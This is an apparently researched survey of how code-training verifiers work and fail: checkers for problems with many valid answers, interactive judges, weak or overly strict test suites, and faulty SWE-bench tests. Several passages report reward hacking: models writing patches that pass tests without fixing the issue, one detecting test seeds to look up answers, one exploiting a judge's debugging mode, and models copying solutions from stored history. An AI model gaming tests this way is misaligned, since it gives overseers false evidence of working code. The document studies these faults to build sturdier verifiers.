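A good test gives the checker many different valid outputs, all of which it must accept, and many outputs that are almost valid, all of which it must reject. For example, suppose the problem is to split a string of digits into groups of two or three, and the reference output for "1234567" is "12-34-567".

| Submitted output | Right verdict | Faulty checker that this exposes |
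|---|---|---|
| 12-34-567 | Accept | One that misreads the format |
| 123-45-67 | Accept | One that only compares with the reference |
| 1-23-45-67 | Reject | One with no minimum group length |
| 123-4567 | Reject | One with no maximum group length |
| 12-34-56 | Reject | One that looks only at group lengths |
| 12-43-567 | Reject | One that counts the digits but doesn't compare them |
| (nothing) | Reject | One that accepts an empty list of groups |

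A test that uses only the first and last rows is weak because bad checkers can pass it. Exact match passes, though it rejects correct answers that differ from the reference, and so does a checker that accepts any non-empty text. The test does catch a few serious mistakes, such as a checker that accepts everything because it reads the reference file instead of the submission.

Before Zheng and colleagues use a checker, they require it to accept known solutions and to reject empty or known incorrect outputs. Accepting a known solution is evidence that the checker can recognize another valid answer if exact match rejected that solution, but it shows very little if the solution prints the reference output.

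#### Finding valid outputs

The obvious way to get valid outputs is to run accepted human solutions on inputs with many correct answers and keep every distinct output. If all the solutions print the same text, the tester needs other inputs or solutions that use other methods. The tester also has to run the checker directly, because a shortcut like the one in *ScaleBox* would accept matching outputs without running the checker.

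A tester can make more valid outputs without a solver. In the scheduling problem, the tester can start from one valid order and swap neighboring tasks when neither is a prerequisite for the other. A few hundred swaps produce a varied set of valid orders, and a checker that rejects any of them is too strict.

For very small inputs, the tester can try every output of a given form. There are 64 ways to place hyphens in the six gaps of "1234567", and exactly three are valid. If the checker accepts any other number of them, it has a bug. This test would catch every mistake about group lengths for that string, but it wouldn't catch a checker that accepts outputs with changed digits.

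#### Finding invalid outputs

The most informative invalid outputs for testing a checker break only one rule each. If an output breaks three rules, a checker that detects only one of the violations will still reject it. For a problem that asks for a route and its length, useful test cases include a route with one nonexistent road, a valid route with the wrong length printed above it, and a valid route that is slightly too long.

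Incorrect human submissions contain mistakes that a tester might not think of. But a wrong program, like the one that always prints the tasks in increasing order, can still print a valid output for some inputs, and the checker should accept those outputs. The tester can therefore compare each verdict with a trusted checker's, as Zheng and colleagues did, or look at each program's overall result on a strong set of inputs.

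If no trusted checker exists, two checkers written by different models can partly replace it. When they disagree about an output, at least one is wrong, and a person can look at that case. Agreement is less conclusive because both models may have misread the same sentence in the problem statement.

#### Searching for outputs that fool the checker

*CodeHacker* uses a language model to search for errors that make a checker too loose or too strict. In a "deception attack", the model constructs a wrong output that resembles a valid one, for example by satisfying only some of the conditions, and the attack succeeds if the checker accepts it. In a "rejection attack", the model looks for a valid output that differs from the reference and that the checker rejects. After a successful attack, the model repairs the checker using the output that exposed the fault.

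The attacking model can be wrong about which outputs are valid, and a repair based on a false example would damage a good checker. *CodeHacker* therefore restricts these examples to tiny inputs and makes the model derive the answer step by step. A second model must confirm the input, the reasoning and the output before any repair.

The team tried this on 1,000 problems with checkers from Wang and colleagues' dataset. It measured both rates on human submissions after it had removed invalid test inputs:

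| Checkers | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.50% | 82.08% |
| After repair | 96.62% | 84.04% |

The repairs reduced both kinds of error, so fewer false negatives don't always mean more false positives. That trade-off occurs when a checker replaces exact match, but here a better checker replaced a worse one. The average gains over 1,000 problems are small, but a faulty checker can make every reward for its problem wrong. Most of the remaining false positives occurred because the test inputs were too easy. When the team added harder inputs and kept the repaired checkers, the true negative rate rose to 96.05%.

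Human experts still reviewed every checker that the process changed. In fewer than 5% of cases, the model couldn't produce a correct checker or input validator, so an expert had to write or fix it. Most of these cases were hard problems, with a Codeforces rating above 2000. Judging an output for such problems can require a difficult algorithm, such as one for testing graph isomorphism or computing geometric intersections to high precision.

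## Interactive problems, where the judge answers back

In an interactive problem, the program has to request some of its input while it runs. A guide by MikeMirzayanov on Codeforces gives a simple example. A judge program, called the interactor, stores a hidden whole number from 1 to 1,000,000. The submitted program prints a number, and the interactor returns whether the hidden number is smaller than the printed one. The program can make up to 25 such queries before it prints its answer.

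A stored output isn't enough to judge this problem, because what the program reads depends on what it has asked. One correct program might ask about 500,001 first and another about 400,000, so they need different replies and print different text. The final answer is unique and could be checked against a stored copy, but the program can't find it without the replies. A dataset builder could store a reply to each of the million possible questions, but the interactor would still have to look up each reply and send it while the program runs. If replies can also depend on earlier questions, the builder would have to store a reply for every possible sequence of questions.

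### Queries, replies and transcripts

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 322 interactive contest problems, describes the exchange formally. Let x be the hidden test data, S the submitted program and J the interactor. In round t, S sends a query qₜ and J sends a reply rₜ. The transcript τₜ lists all queries and replies up to that round. After T rounds, S prints its final answer a.

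```
query        q_t = S(τ_{t-1})
reply        r_t = J(x, τ_{t-1}, q_t)
transcript   τ_t = τ_{t-1} followed by (q_t, r_t)
answer       a   = S(τ_T)
```

The program's queries and answer depend only on what it has seen so far. Only the interactor has access to x.

The problem statement also sets a budget of B queries and a protocol that specifies the message format and when the exchange ends. The verifier accepts the program only if the transcript follows the protocol and uses at most B queries, and a is correct for x. An ordinary checker tests only the output, whereas this verifier rejects a program that prints the right number after 26 queries.

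For a smaller example, take a hidden number from 1 to 8 and a budget of three questions of the form "Is it at most k?". Binary search always asks about the middle of the remaining range. If the hidden number is 6, the exchange goes like this:

| Query | Reply | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4? | No | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| At most 6? | Yes | 5, 6 |
| At most 5? | No | 6 |

The program prints 6 and passes. Every question halves the range, so the method works for all eight numbers. No method can always find the number with two questions, because two yes/no replies can form only four sequences, so some hidden numbers would share one. For a million numbers, 20 questions are enough, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The guide's budget of 25 leaves five to spare.

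### Fixed and adaptive interactors

A poor program might ask about 1, 2 and 3 in turn, stop at the first "yes", and guess 4 if all the replies are "no". If the interactor fixed the hidden number at 2 before the exchange began, the replies are "no" and "yes", and the program correctly prints 2. It also passes if the number is 1, 3 or 4. A suite of ten randomly chosen hidden numbers would therefore miss the fault about one time in 1,024, and a suite with only numbers up to 4 would always miss it.

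An adaptive interactor tracks every number that fits its replies so far and gives whichever reply leaves more of them possible, rather than choosing a number in advance.

| Query | Possible after "yes" | Possible after "no" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1? | 1 | 2 to 8 | No |
| At most 2? | 2 | 3 to 8 | No |
| At most 3? | 3 | 4 to 8 | No |

Five numbers remain, so whichever one the program prints, the interactor can point to another that fits all the replies and reject the program. It can't reject binary search this way, because binary search reduces the possibilities to four, then two, then one. In this game, a single adaptive run exposes a weakness that might take several fixed tests to find. In other games, the reply that leaves the most possibilities isn't always the hardest for the program, because a small set can take more questions to separate than a large one. An adaptive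 interactor can therefore still accept a wrong program.

Adaptive replies are fair only if the problem statement allows them. A commenter on MikeMirzayanov's guide asked for statements to be explicit about this, because some randomized solutions work only if the hidden data is fixed. For example, suppose 50 of 100 boxes contain a coin, and a program has to find a coin by opening at most 20 boxes. If the coins are already in place, opening boxes at random fails less than once in a million attempts. But an adaptive interactor could report that all 20 opened boxes are empty, since the other 80 can hold all 50 coins, so the program would always fail. If the statement specifies that the coins don't move, rejecting the program is a false negative.

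Li and colleagues use an adaptive interactor only if the problem statement lets replies depend on the exchange so far. Otherwise, they fix the hidden data before the exchange begins. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) warn contestants in the International Collegiate Programming Contest that, in any interactive problem, the judge program may adapt its replies to expose errors.

One Codeforces problem in *InteractBench* shows how precise an adaptive interactor can be. The program has to identify a hidden number from 1 to n and must submit all its questions at once. Each question lists some numbers, and the reply indicates whether the hidden number is in the first half of the list, in the second half or absent. The interactor may withhold one reply, and it can choose both the hidden number and the missing reply after receiving every question. The program must use the fewest questions that guarantee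 success. For n = 9 the minimum is three, because the two remaining replies can form 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The interactor tries each question as the missing one and groups the numbers that would produce the same remaining replies. If any group has more than one member, the interactor rejects the program. Since the program can't change its questions after submitting them, this test covers every case.

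A judge can also reject lucky guesses without changing the hidden data. In a problem from an ICPC regional contest, the program compares pairs of applicants and must name the K strongest. The ranking is fixed, but the program passes only if its comparisons rule out every other set of K. Under this rule, the poor program above would fail when it guessed 4 even if the hidden number was 4, because 5 to 8 also fit the replies.

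### Running two programs at once

The harness, the software that runs the tests, has to start the submitted program and the interactor as separate processes and connect the output of each to the input of the other. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for contest problems, gives the input file only to the interactor, and the submitted program receives only what the interactor sends. In training, this separation prevents a program from earning the reward by reading the file instead of asking questions. With testlib, according to Codeforces, an interactor can also write its results to a file for a checker to judge later.

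The most common technical problem is buffering. To save time, most languages collect printed text in memory and send it in batches. If the program waits for a reply while its question is still in the buffer, the interactor is also waiting for the question, and neither can continue. The program has to flush the buffer after each message, for instance with `print(k, flush=True)` in Python.

Li and colleagues found this bug in a program that GPT-5.2 wrote for a problem that has several test cases in one run. The program printed its answer to a case without flushing, then waited for the next case. The interactor never received the answer, so it never sent the next case.

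That program had used 0 milliseconds of processor time when the harness stopped it. A limit on processor time alone would have let it wait forever, so the harness also needs a limit on elapsed time. But elapsed time is a poor measure of efficiency because it includes the interactor's work. Under the ICPC rules, the judge program's time doesn't count against the contestant. Li and colleagues apply the problem's limit to processor time and use a generous cap on elapsed time to catch programs that hang.

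The harness must also work out whether the submission or the judge program is at fault. Kattis reserves exit code 42 for a correct submission and 43 for a wrong one, and treats any other code as a failure of the judge program. An ordinary crash therefore can't be mistaken for a verdict, as it could with the Python checkers. But a faulty submission can also make an interactor crash. In one *InteractBench* case, a program by Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't read the line indicating whether its last answer was right. It then parsed that line as the start of the next case and exited early, and the interactor crashed when it tried to write to the stopped program. A harness that blamed the interactor for every crash would therefore discard a sound problem.

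Li and colleagues give each failed run one label. They use the usual labels for compilation errors, crashes, time, memory and wrong answers, and add others for protocol errors, exhausted budgets and programs that stall. A program by DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, tried to ask about all 1,048,576 possible move sequences in a game that allowed 300,000 questions. All of these labels mean a reward of 0, but developers can use them to tell whether a model lacks a good method or just mishandles the exchange. However, ICPC warns that timing can change the verdict on an incorrect program. If a program both prints a wrong answer and crashes, it may get either verdict.

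### Writing and testing the interactors

For *InteractBench*, Li and colleagues took 220 problems from Codeforces, 61 from ICPC contests, 24 from the International Olympiad in Informatics and 17 from AtCoder. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote candidate programs to generate the hidden data and candidate interactors to reveal it. Each problem has 100 test cases generated from fixed random seeds, so later runs can use the same cases.

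The team tested each candidate interactor on 15 programs that the official judge had accepted and 30 that a sound interactor should reject. Of those 30, 15 were human submissions that the official judge had rejected, and 15 were programs altered to contain faults, such as a malformed message, one question too many or a reversed comparison. A candidate had to give the right verdict on all 45. If it failed, a model revised it using the record of the exchange. After three rounds, 31 problems still had no acceptable interactor, and human experts finished them.

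This test is demanding by the field's standards, but 15 correct programs are too few to reliably reveal rare false negatives. An interactor that wrongly rejected 5% of correct programs would still accept all 15 about 46% of the time. Where the contest sites allowed it, the team also manually submitted five model-written programs per problem to compare the official verdicts with its own.

One of the problems that needed an expert had a subtle error in its model-written interactor. The interactor holds a list of numbers from 1 to 4. The program picks three positions, and the reply is 0 if those three numbers can't be the sides of a triangle, or otherwise 16 times the square of the triangle's area. The program must print the whole list, or −1 if the replies can't determine it. The error was to treat every list of four or more numbers as determined if any three of them formed a triangle.

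The lists (1, 1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 4) disprove this. In both, the three 1s form a triangle with reply 3, and every other choice gives 0. No program can tell them apart, so the right answer is −1, but the interactor rejected it. The experts added a test for whether changing one number or swapping two would leave every reply the same. They then tried all lists of up to nine numbers, and the new test caught every ambiguous one.

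### How models fail

Li and colleagues sampled ten C++ programs per problem from each of 16 model configurations. The table shows the results for five of those configurations. The last five columns divide each model's failed runs by cause.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Wrong answer | Protocol error | Budget exceeded | Stalled | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.4% | 62% | 12% | 12% | 2% | 12% |
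| GPT-5.2 | 54.2% | 61% | 16% | 10% | 2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 33.2% | 65% | 13% | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 42% | 11% | 3% | 40% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 51% | 12% | 8% | 1% | 28% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the table shows how they failed rather than what current models can do. The low score for Claude Opus 4.5 also needs some caution, because a fifth of its failures were programs that didn't compile. That is surprising for a strong coding model and might come from how the team collected its responses.

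For the two best models, about a quarter of the failures came from the exchange with the judge, through protocol errors, exhausted budgets and stalls. GPT-OSS-120B stalled far more often, in some cases because it wrote a program for an ordinary problem, which then waited for input that never came.

Protocol errors seem easier to fix than bad questioning strategies. GPT-5.2 raised the share of problems it solved from 53% to 68% over five rounds of revising its failed programs using feedback from the runs. Protocol errors fell from 14% to 4% of failures, while wrong answers stayed at just over 60%. Training might produce a similar pattern, with quick gains from learning to flush output and follow the format and slower gains from learning what to ask, but this experiment didn't change the model's weights.

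Sampling more programs also helped. Gemini 3 Pro solved 37% of the hard problems in one attempt and 60% within five. Mixed results like these suit GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. Qwen3-14B solved none of the hard problems in ten attempts, so it would have learned nothing from them with groups of that size.

#### Revealing the hidden data

To estimate how much of the difficulty comes from having to question the judge, Li and colleagues gave five models a version of 150 problems in which the program reads all the hidden data at the start and only has to print the final answer.

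| Model | Data hidden | Data revealed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 31.3% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (no reasoning) | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-14B (reasoning) | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-14B (no reasoning) | 1.1% | 18.0% |

Every model did better with the data revealed, so hiding it makes the problems harder. But revealing the data also removes much of the algorithmic work, so the gap doesn't measure skill at following a protocol. In the number-guessing game, for example, the model only has to copy the input. Converting interactive problems this way would simplify the verifier, but the problems would no longer test the same skill.

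GPT-5.2 failed on 23% of the problems even with the data revealed, mostly because its answers were wrong. Many of the problems evidently require a difficult computation as well as good questions.

### What training would need

Most training datasets exclude interactive problems. Wang and colleagues removed them from *CodeContests+* during data cleaning, and the *AceReason-Nemotron* filter also removed them. Cai and colleagues left them out of *CodeContests-O* to keep the testing environment uniform and automated.

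Leaving out interactive problems shrinks a dataset only modestly. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has 21 interactive problems among 584 from major contests, or about 4%. The omission may matter more for the range of skills a model learns. On the same benchmark, o4-mini-high's rating on the Codeforces scale was 2116 overall but only about 1500 on interactive problems.

Interactive problems would be easier to include if their interactors were built automatically. In *AutoCode*, a language model introduces small faults into a reference solution, such as replacing "<" with "≤", and writes three candidate interactors. The system picks the interactor that rejects the most faulty versions while still accepting the original solution.

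This needs only one correct program, but it doesn't test how the interactor treats other correct programs. In the game with numbers from 1 to 8, a reference solution that uses binary search might never ask about 8, so nobody would notice if the interactor wrongly treated that legal question as a protocol error. Rejecting as many altered programs as possible can also be the wrong goal, because some of them are still correct. A binary search that wastes two questions is correct if the budget has five to spare, so an interactor that rejects it is too strict.

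*AutoCode* agreed with 98.7% of the official verdicts on 720 recent Codeforces problems, some of them interactive. That average is weak evidence about the interactors, because if 4% of the problems were interactive and they caused all the disagreements, agreement on them would be only about 67%. A builder would want a separate figure for interactive problems, measured on correct programs that use different strategies.

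Running the interactors also takes time. With 16 rollouts per problem and 100 test cases each, a single problem can require 1,600 paired runs, and every question adds a delay while one process waits for the other. With a ten-second limit on elapsed time per case, a program that stalls on every case would take nearly 17 minutes to test. If the reward is all-or-nothing, the harness can stop at the first failed case, which avoids most of this wasted time.

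The interactor also has to handle whatever a policy does, including printing enormous numbers, printing endlessly or printing nothing. Zheng and colleagues report that a model exploited a judge's debugging mode, so an interactor used for rewards shouldn't have one. If the interactor makes random choices, it should use a fixed seed, or the same program could earn different rewards on different runs.

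## Test suites that are too weak or too strict

In the maximum-subarray problem, a program reads a list of whole numbers and prints the largest sum of any unbroken, non-empty stretch of the list. For 3, −5, 4, −1, 2 the answer is 5, the sum of the last three numbers. Every list has exactly one correct output, so exact match judges each output without error. The verifier can still reward a wrong program, such as this one:

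```
best = 0
current = 0
for x in numbers:
    current = max(x, current + x)
    best = max(best, current)
print(best)
```

The loop is correct. `current` holds the largest sum of a stretch that ends at the latest number, and `best` holds the largest sum so far. The bug is in the first line, which sets the starting value to 0. If every number is negative, every sum is below 0, so the program prints 0. For −3, −1, −2, it should print −1. The output is correct for any list with at least one number that isn't negative.

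Random tests rarely expose this bug. If a generator draws ten numbers uniformly from −100 to 100, all ten are negative about once in 1,100 lists, so a suite of 100 such lists misses the bug 91% of the time. Longer lists are even less likely to be all negative. A tester who thinks of the case needs only one test, but has to read the problem statement closely, because if the statement allowed an empty stretch, 0 would be the right answer and the program would be correct.

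Gupta and Joshi found that program tests mostly err by accepting wrong answers, while rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct ones. When one team multiplied the number of tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, by 80, the measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

### Correct but too slow

Another solution tries every pair of start and end points. This always gives the right answer, but a list of n numbers has n(n + 1)/2 stretches to check. With 1,000 numbers that is about 500,000 steps, which a computer finishes at once. With 200,000 numbers it is about 20 billion steps, which take more than three minutes at 100 million steps per second, while the single loop above needs only 200,000 passes. If the problem statement allows lists of that length but no test uses one nearly that long, the slow program earns the same reward as the fast one.

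In their paper on *HARDTESTGEN*, a method for building tests, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report that 46% of the programs that pass the tests in CodeContests are correct but too slow for the contests' own tests. Language models seem especially prone to writing programs that are too slow. In the paper's experiments, 30% of the incorrect programs by three models exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those by people.

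A test input may need the right shape as well as a large size to expose a slow program. Suppose the task is to add up the distances from every point of a tree to its root, and a slow program walks from each point to the root separately. A typical random tree with 100,000 points is only a few dozen levels deep, so the walks take a few million steps at most and the program passes. If the same number of points form a single chain, the walks take about 5 billion steps, and the program fails.

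### How builders generate tests

A language model can write small inputs directly, but it can't print a network with a million points. Most recent projects therefore have the model write a program, the generator, that produces inputs. Wang and colleagues ask the model to read the constraints, predict the mistakes contestants might make, and write a generator with adjustable settings. The model also supplies about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings. For the maximum-subarray problem, with up to 200,000 numbers between −10⁹ and 10⁹, some useful settings would be:

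| Generated list | Faulty program that it exposes |
|---|---|
| 10 numbers from −100 to 100 | One with a basic error in the method |
| 10 numbers from −100 to −1 | One that starts the best sum at 0 |
| A single number | One that assumes at least two |
| 200,000 numbers over the full range | One that tries every stretch |
| 200,000 numbers, all equal to 10⁹ | One that stores sums in 32 bits, which overflow |

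The generator takes its random seed from the text of the command, so the same command gives the same input on any machine. Adding a meaningless label to the command changes the seed and produces a new input of the same kind.

Next, the input validator checks each input against the constraints. Suppose the generator produces an empty list, which the problem statement forbids. There is no correct answer, but the reference solution might still print something, such as its very low starting value. A different correct program might try to read the first number of the list and crash. If this test stays in the suite, that program is wrongly rejected, which is a false negative. The validator reports the broken constraint, and the model revises the generator until every input passes.

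Language models write the validators too. Wang and colleagues run each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which are valid by definition, so a validator that rejects them must be wrong. This doesn't catch a validator that overlooks a constraint, because valid samples still pass, and Wang and colleagues have no automatic remedy for that error. Professional problem setters make it too, and one problem at the 2007 ICPC world finals had an invalid test.

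Finally, the reference solution runs on each valid input to produce the reference output. To guard against a faulty reference, He and colleagues run up to eight human solutions and keep the results only if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Generating the tests with GPT-4o cost them an average of 23 cents per problem.

### What an audit of older tests found

DeepMind built its CodeContests dataset before this method existed and made most of the tests by mutation, which means altering existing inputs. A small alteration can easily break a constraint, for example by adding a prerequisite that makes a schedule circular. When Wang and colleagues ran their validators on all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, only 67.1% were valid.

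Some of the invalid inputs do no harm. For example, a list one number longer than the limit still has a right answer, and most correct programs will find it. The percentage also depends on the validators, which may omit some constraints and implement others incorrectly. To find out how the tests affect verdicts, Wang and colleagues measured the true positive and true negative rates for each of 10,166 problems, using 1.72 million human submissions with known labels. This took more than 300 million program runs.

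On over 4,000 problems, about two in five, the old tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions. They also rejected at least 90% of the incorrect submissions on those problems, but only because they rejected almost everything. Wang and colleagues trace these failures to invalid inputs and to the lack of checkers for problems with several correct outputs.

Valid tests matter more than numerous ones. The old dataset has about 101 tests per problem. With only 25 new tests per problem, over 80% more problems reached 90% on both rates than with the old tests, and with 98 new tests almost twice as many did. The new tests came with new checkers, so the gains may not come from better inputs alone. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on each dataset, but that comparison belongs with the effects of verifier errors on learning.

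### Inputs aimed at particular mistakes

He et al. measured how much each kind of input contributes. Their dataset, HardTests, has 26,600 problems and combines small inputs written directly by a model, random inputs from generators, and "hacking" inputs. To make the hacking inputs, the model describes several flawed solutions, works out which inputs would make each one fail or run too long, and writes a generator for those inputs. If a problem has only a few possible answers, such as YES and NO, the model writes a separate generator for each answer, so a program that always prints YES can't pass.

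On average, HardTests improved both precision and recall by about 11 percentage points over existing tests. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The table compares HardTests with TACO, an older dataset whose inputs a language model wrote directly.

| Who wrote the programs | Precision, TACO | Precision, HardTests | Recall, TACO | Recall, HardTests |
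|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 93.2% | 75.4% | 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 93.0% |

Recall rose in every row, but precision on human programs fell slightly. Precision rose most for the weakest model, and He and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to write correct but slow programs. For that model, precision was 42.4% with the small inputs alone, 64.7% after adding random inputs from generators, and 79.2% after also adding the hacking inputs. These additions lowered recall by less than one point, so they rejected very few correct programs. On the hardest problems, precision was still only 55.9%, up from 17.8% with TACO. A policy as strong as that model would get almost half of its rewards on those problems for wrong programs.

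HardTests relies on mistakes that a model imagines, while *CodeHacker* starts from an actual faulty program and looks for an input that breaks it. The model can run the program on tiny inputs to test a suspicion and calculate the program's worst-case number of steps. It then writes a generator for the full-sized attack. An attack counts only if the input passes the validator, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target program fails.

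Some of these attacks find bugs that random testing would almost never reveal. Many programs compare long strings by hashing each one to a single number and treating strings with equal numbers as identical. If there are a billion possible numbers, two different strings have about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the same one. But a few tens of thousands of random strings probably include a pair with the same number, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of strings. *CodeHacker* searches for such a pair and puts it into a test. Contest rules count the program as wrong, although a developer training a model for ordinary software might not want to penalize such an unlikely failure.

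Cai and colleagues revise their tests against many human submissions instead of a single target, replacing the commands that expose few errors. On 11 million solutions, the finished tests accepted 89.37% of the correct ones and rejected 90.89% of the incorrect ones, with an average of only 40 tests per problem. The team refined the tests on solutions from the same pool, so the rates may be lower for other programs, including those a policy writes during training, which can contain bugs that no contestant submitted.

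### When the answer is a code change

Many training tasks now ask for a change to existing software. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and starts with a GitHub issue, a public report of a bug or missing feature. An AI agent reads the issue and writes a patch, which is an edit to the project's code. The benchmark then runs tests written for the reference patch, the one the project's developers accepted for the same issue. These tests fail on the old code. The benchmark also runs older tests that must still pass.

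These tests check what the code does, so a patch doesn't have to match the reference text. But a test has to call the code somehow, and the developers wrote their tests for one particular patch, so the tests may depend on a function name, an error message or a structure that isn't in the issue. They can then reject a correct patch, just as exact match can reject a correct output when a problem has several.

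#### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It hired software engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three per task, and released 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified. A later audit found that many bad tests had survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team confirmed any problem they found.

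| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of one implementation | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check features that the task description omits | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

One set of narrow tests is for pylint, a tool that analyzes Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a new function from the reference patch that doesn't appear in the issue. A correct patch that gives the function a different name fails with an import error before any test checks its behavior.

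Wide tests check behavior that the task description doesn't mention. In one task from a mathematics library, the reference patch fixed three separate issues with the function `nthroot_mod`, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The other 362 tasks probably have fewer faults of this kind, since o3 solved them reliably.

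Tests that are too strict can reward a model for remembering a project's history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Training on such a task would reinforce this kind of recall, because a model that relies only on the description has almost no way to pass.

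OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI then withdrew its endorsement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' stored history.

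#### Tests that accept wrong patches

The same benchmarks also have tests that are too weak. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models try to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that passed the tests without solving the issue. The models saw the issue, the tests and usually the start of the reference patch. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch on at least one input. The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

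| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks with a difference on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends heavily on the attacker as well as on the tests. A patch can also behave differently from the reference and still be a valid fix. The last column is a stricter measure. Some patches were plainly wrong, including one that set up a secure database connection only for the exact file names in the test.

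Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier version of the audit, which put the rate for Sonnet 4 at about 28.5%. Rajan lowered the rate after finding that on three of the 14 supposedly hackable tasks, every patch that passed was the reference fix. When a fix is a line or two long, a model that looks for the shortest way to pass the tests may write the fix.

Agents that aren't asked to cheat submit wrong patches much less often. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and then served as training data for an open coding agent. About 19% gave a different result from the reference on an input described in the issue, but a model that reviewed these cases judged only 6.9% of all the patches to be wrong. A similar check on data released by NVIDIA gave 2.3%. No person labeled these cases, and these checks can miss errors. Still, a few wrong patches were blatant, including one that detected the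 random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They wrote tests for code that the old ones didn't reach, and created plausible wrong patches to find further gaps. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, though, if the new tests are too strict.

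#### Repairing the tests

Adding tests can easily turn false positives into false negatives. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, the one patch known to be right. A second model, asked whether the new tests worked, classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

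Rajan therefore keeps a new test only if the reference patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it. In a larger experiment, this produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches. This filter is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't detect narrow tests. The pylint test passes it because the reference patch contains `get_annotation` and a patch that does nothing doesn't. To find a narrow test, someone has to write another correct patch without looking at the reference.

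*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used this method. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the faults that an automated audit had flagged, and validated each repair with a solution written without reference to the original. The resulting benchmark has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them. This score is strong evidence that few of the remaining tests reject every reasonable patch, but tests that accept wrong patches could also produce it. Rajan tried to get wrong patches past the tests on 100 of the repaired tasks and succeeded on 23.

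### Would a maintainer merge it?

Task writers can avoid narrow tests by specifying every name and behavior that the tests rely on. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) cites a prompt from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that specifies the module's name, the functions it must support and the speed it must reach. This makes the tests fair, just as asking for the smallest valid order makes exact match fair. It also removes part of the work, because a programmer normally has to infer such details from a short request and the existing code.

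FrontierCode, a benchmark by the coding company Cognition, keeps the requests short and asks whether the project's maintainers would merge the patch into their code. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain the grading, which version 2.0 largely keeps:

| What the maintainer cares about | How the benchmark checks it |
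|---|---|
| The patch works | Runs tests, which a language model may first adapt to the patch |
| The project still builds and follows its style rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's new tests are useful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The patch changes only what it should | Limits the files and the number of lines, sometimes with a model's judgment |
| The code is well designed and readable | Has a language model review it |

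A patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores 0, and other patches get a weighted score. Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug that also exists in a related place, the agent should fix both. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI treated tests for unstated requirements as a fault. Cognition includes such tests if a competent programmer could infer the requirements, so someone has to decide what is reasonable to infer. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, at 45.5%.

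The adapted tests address the problem with `get_annotation`. If a patch uses a different function name than the test expects, a model can change the name in the test and then run the test normally. The verdict still comes from running code, but it now depends on the model changing only the names. If the model also removes a check that the patch would have failed, the result is a false positive.

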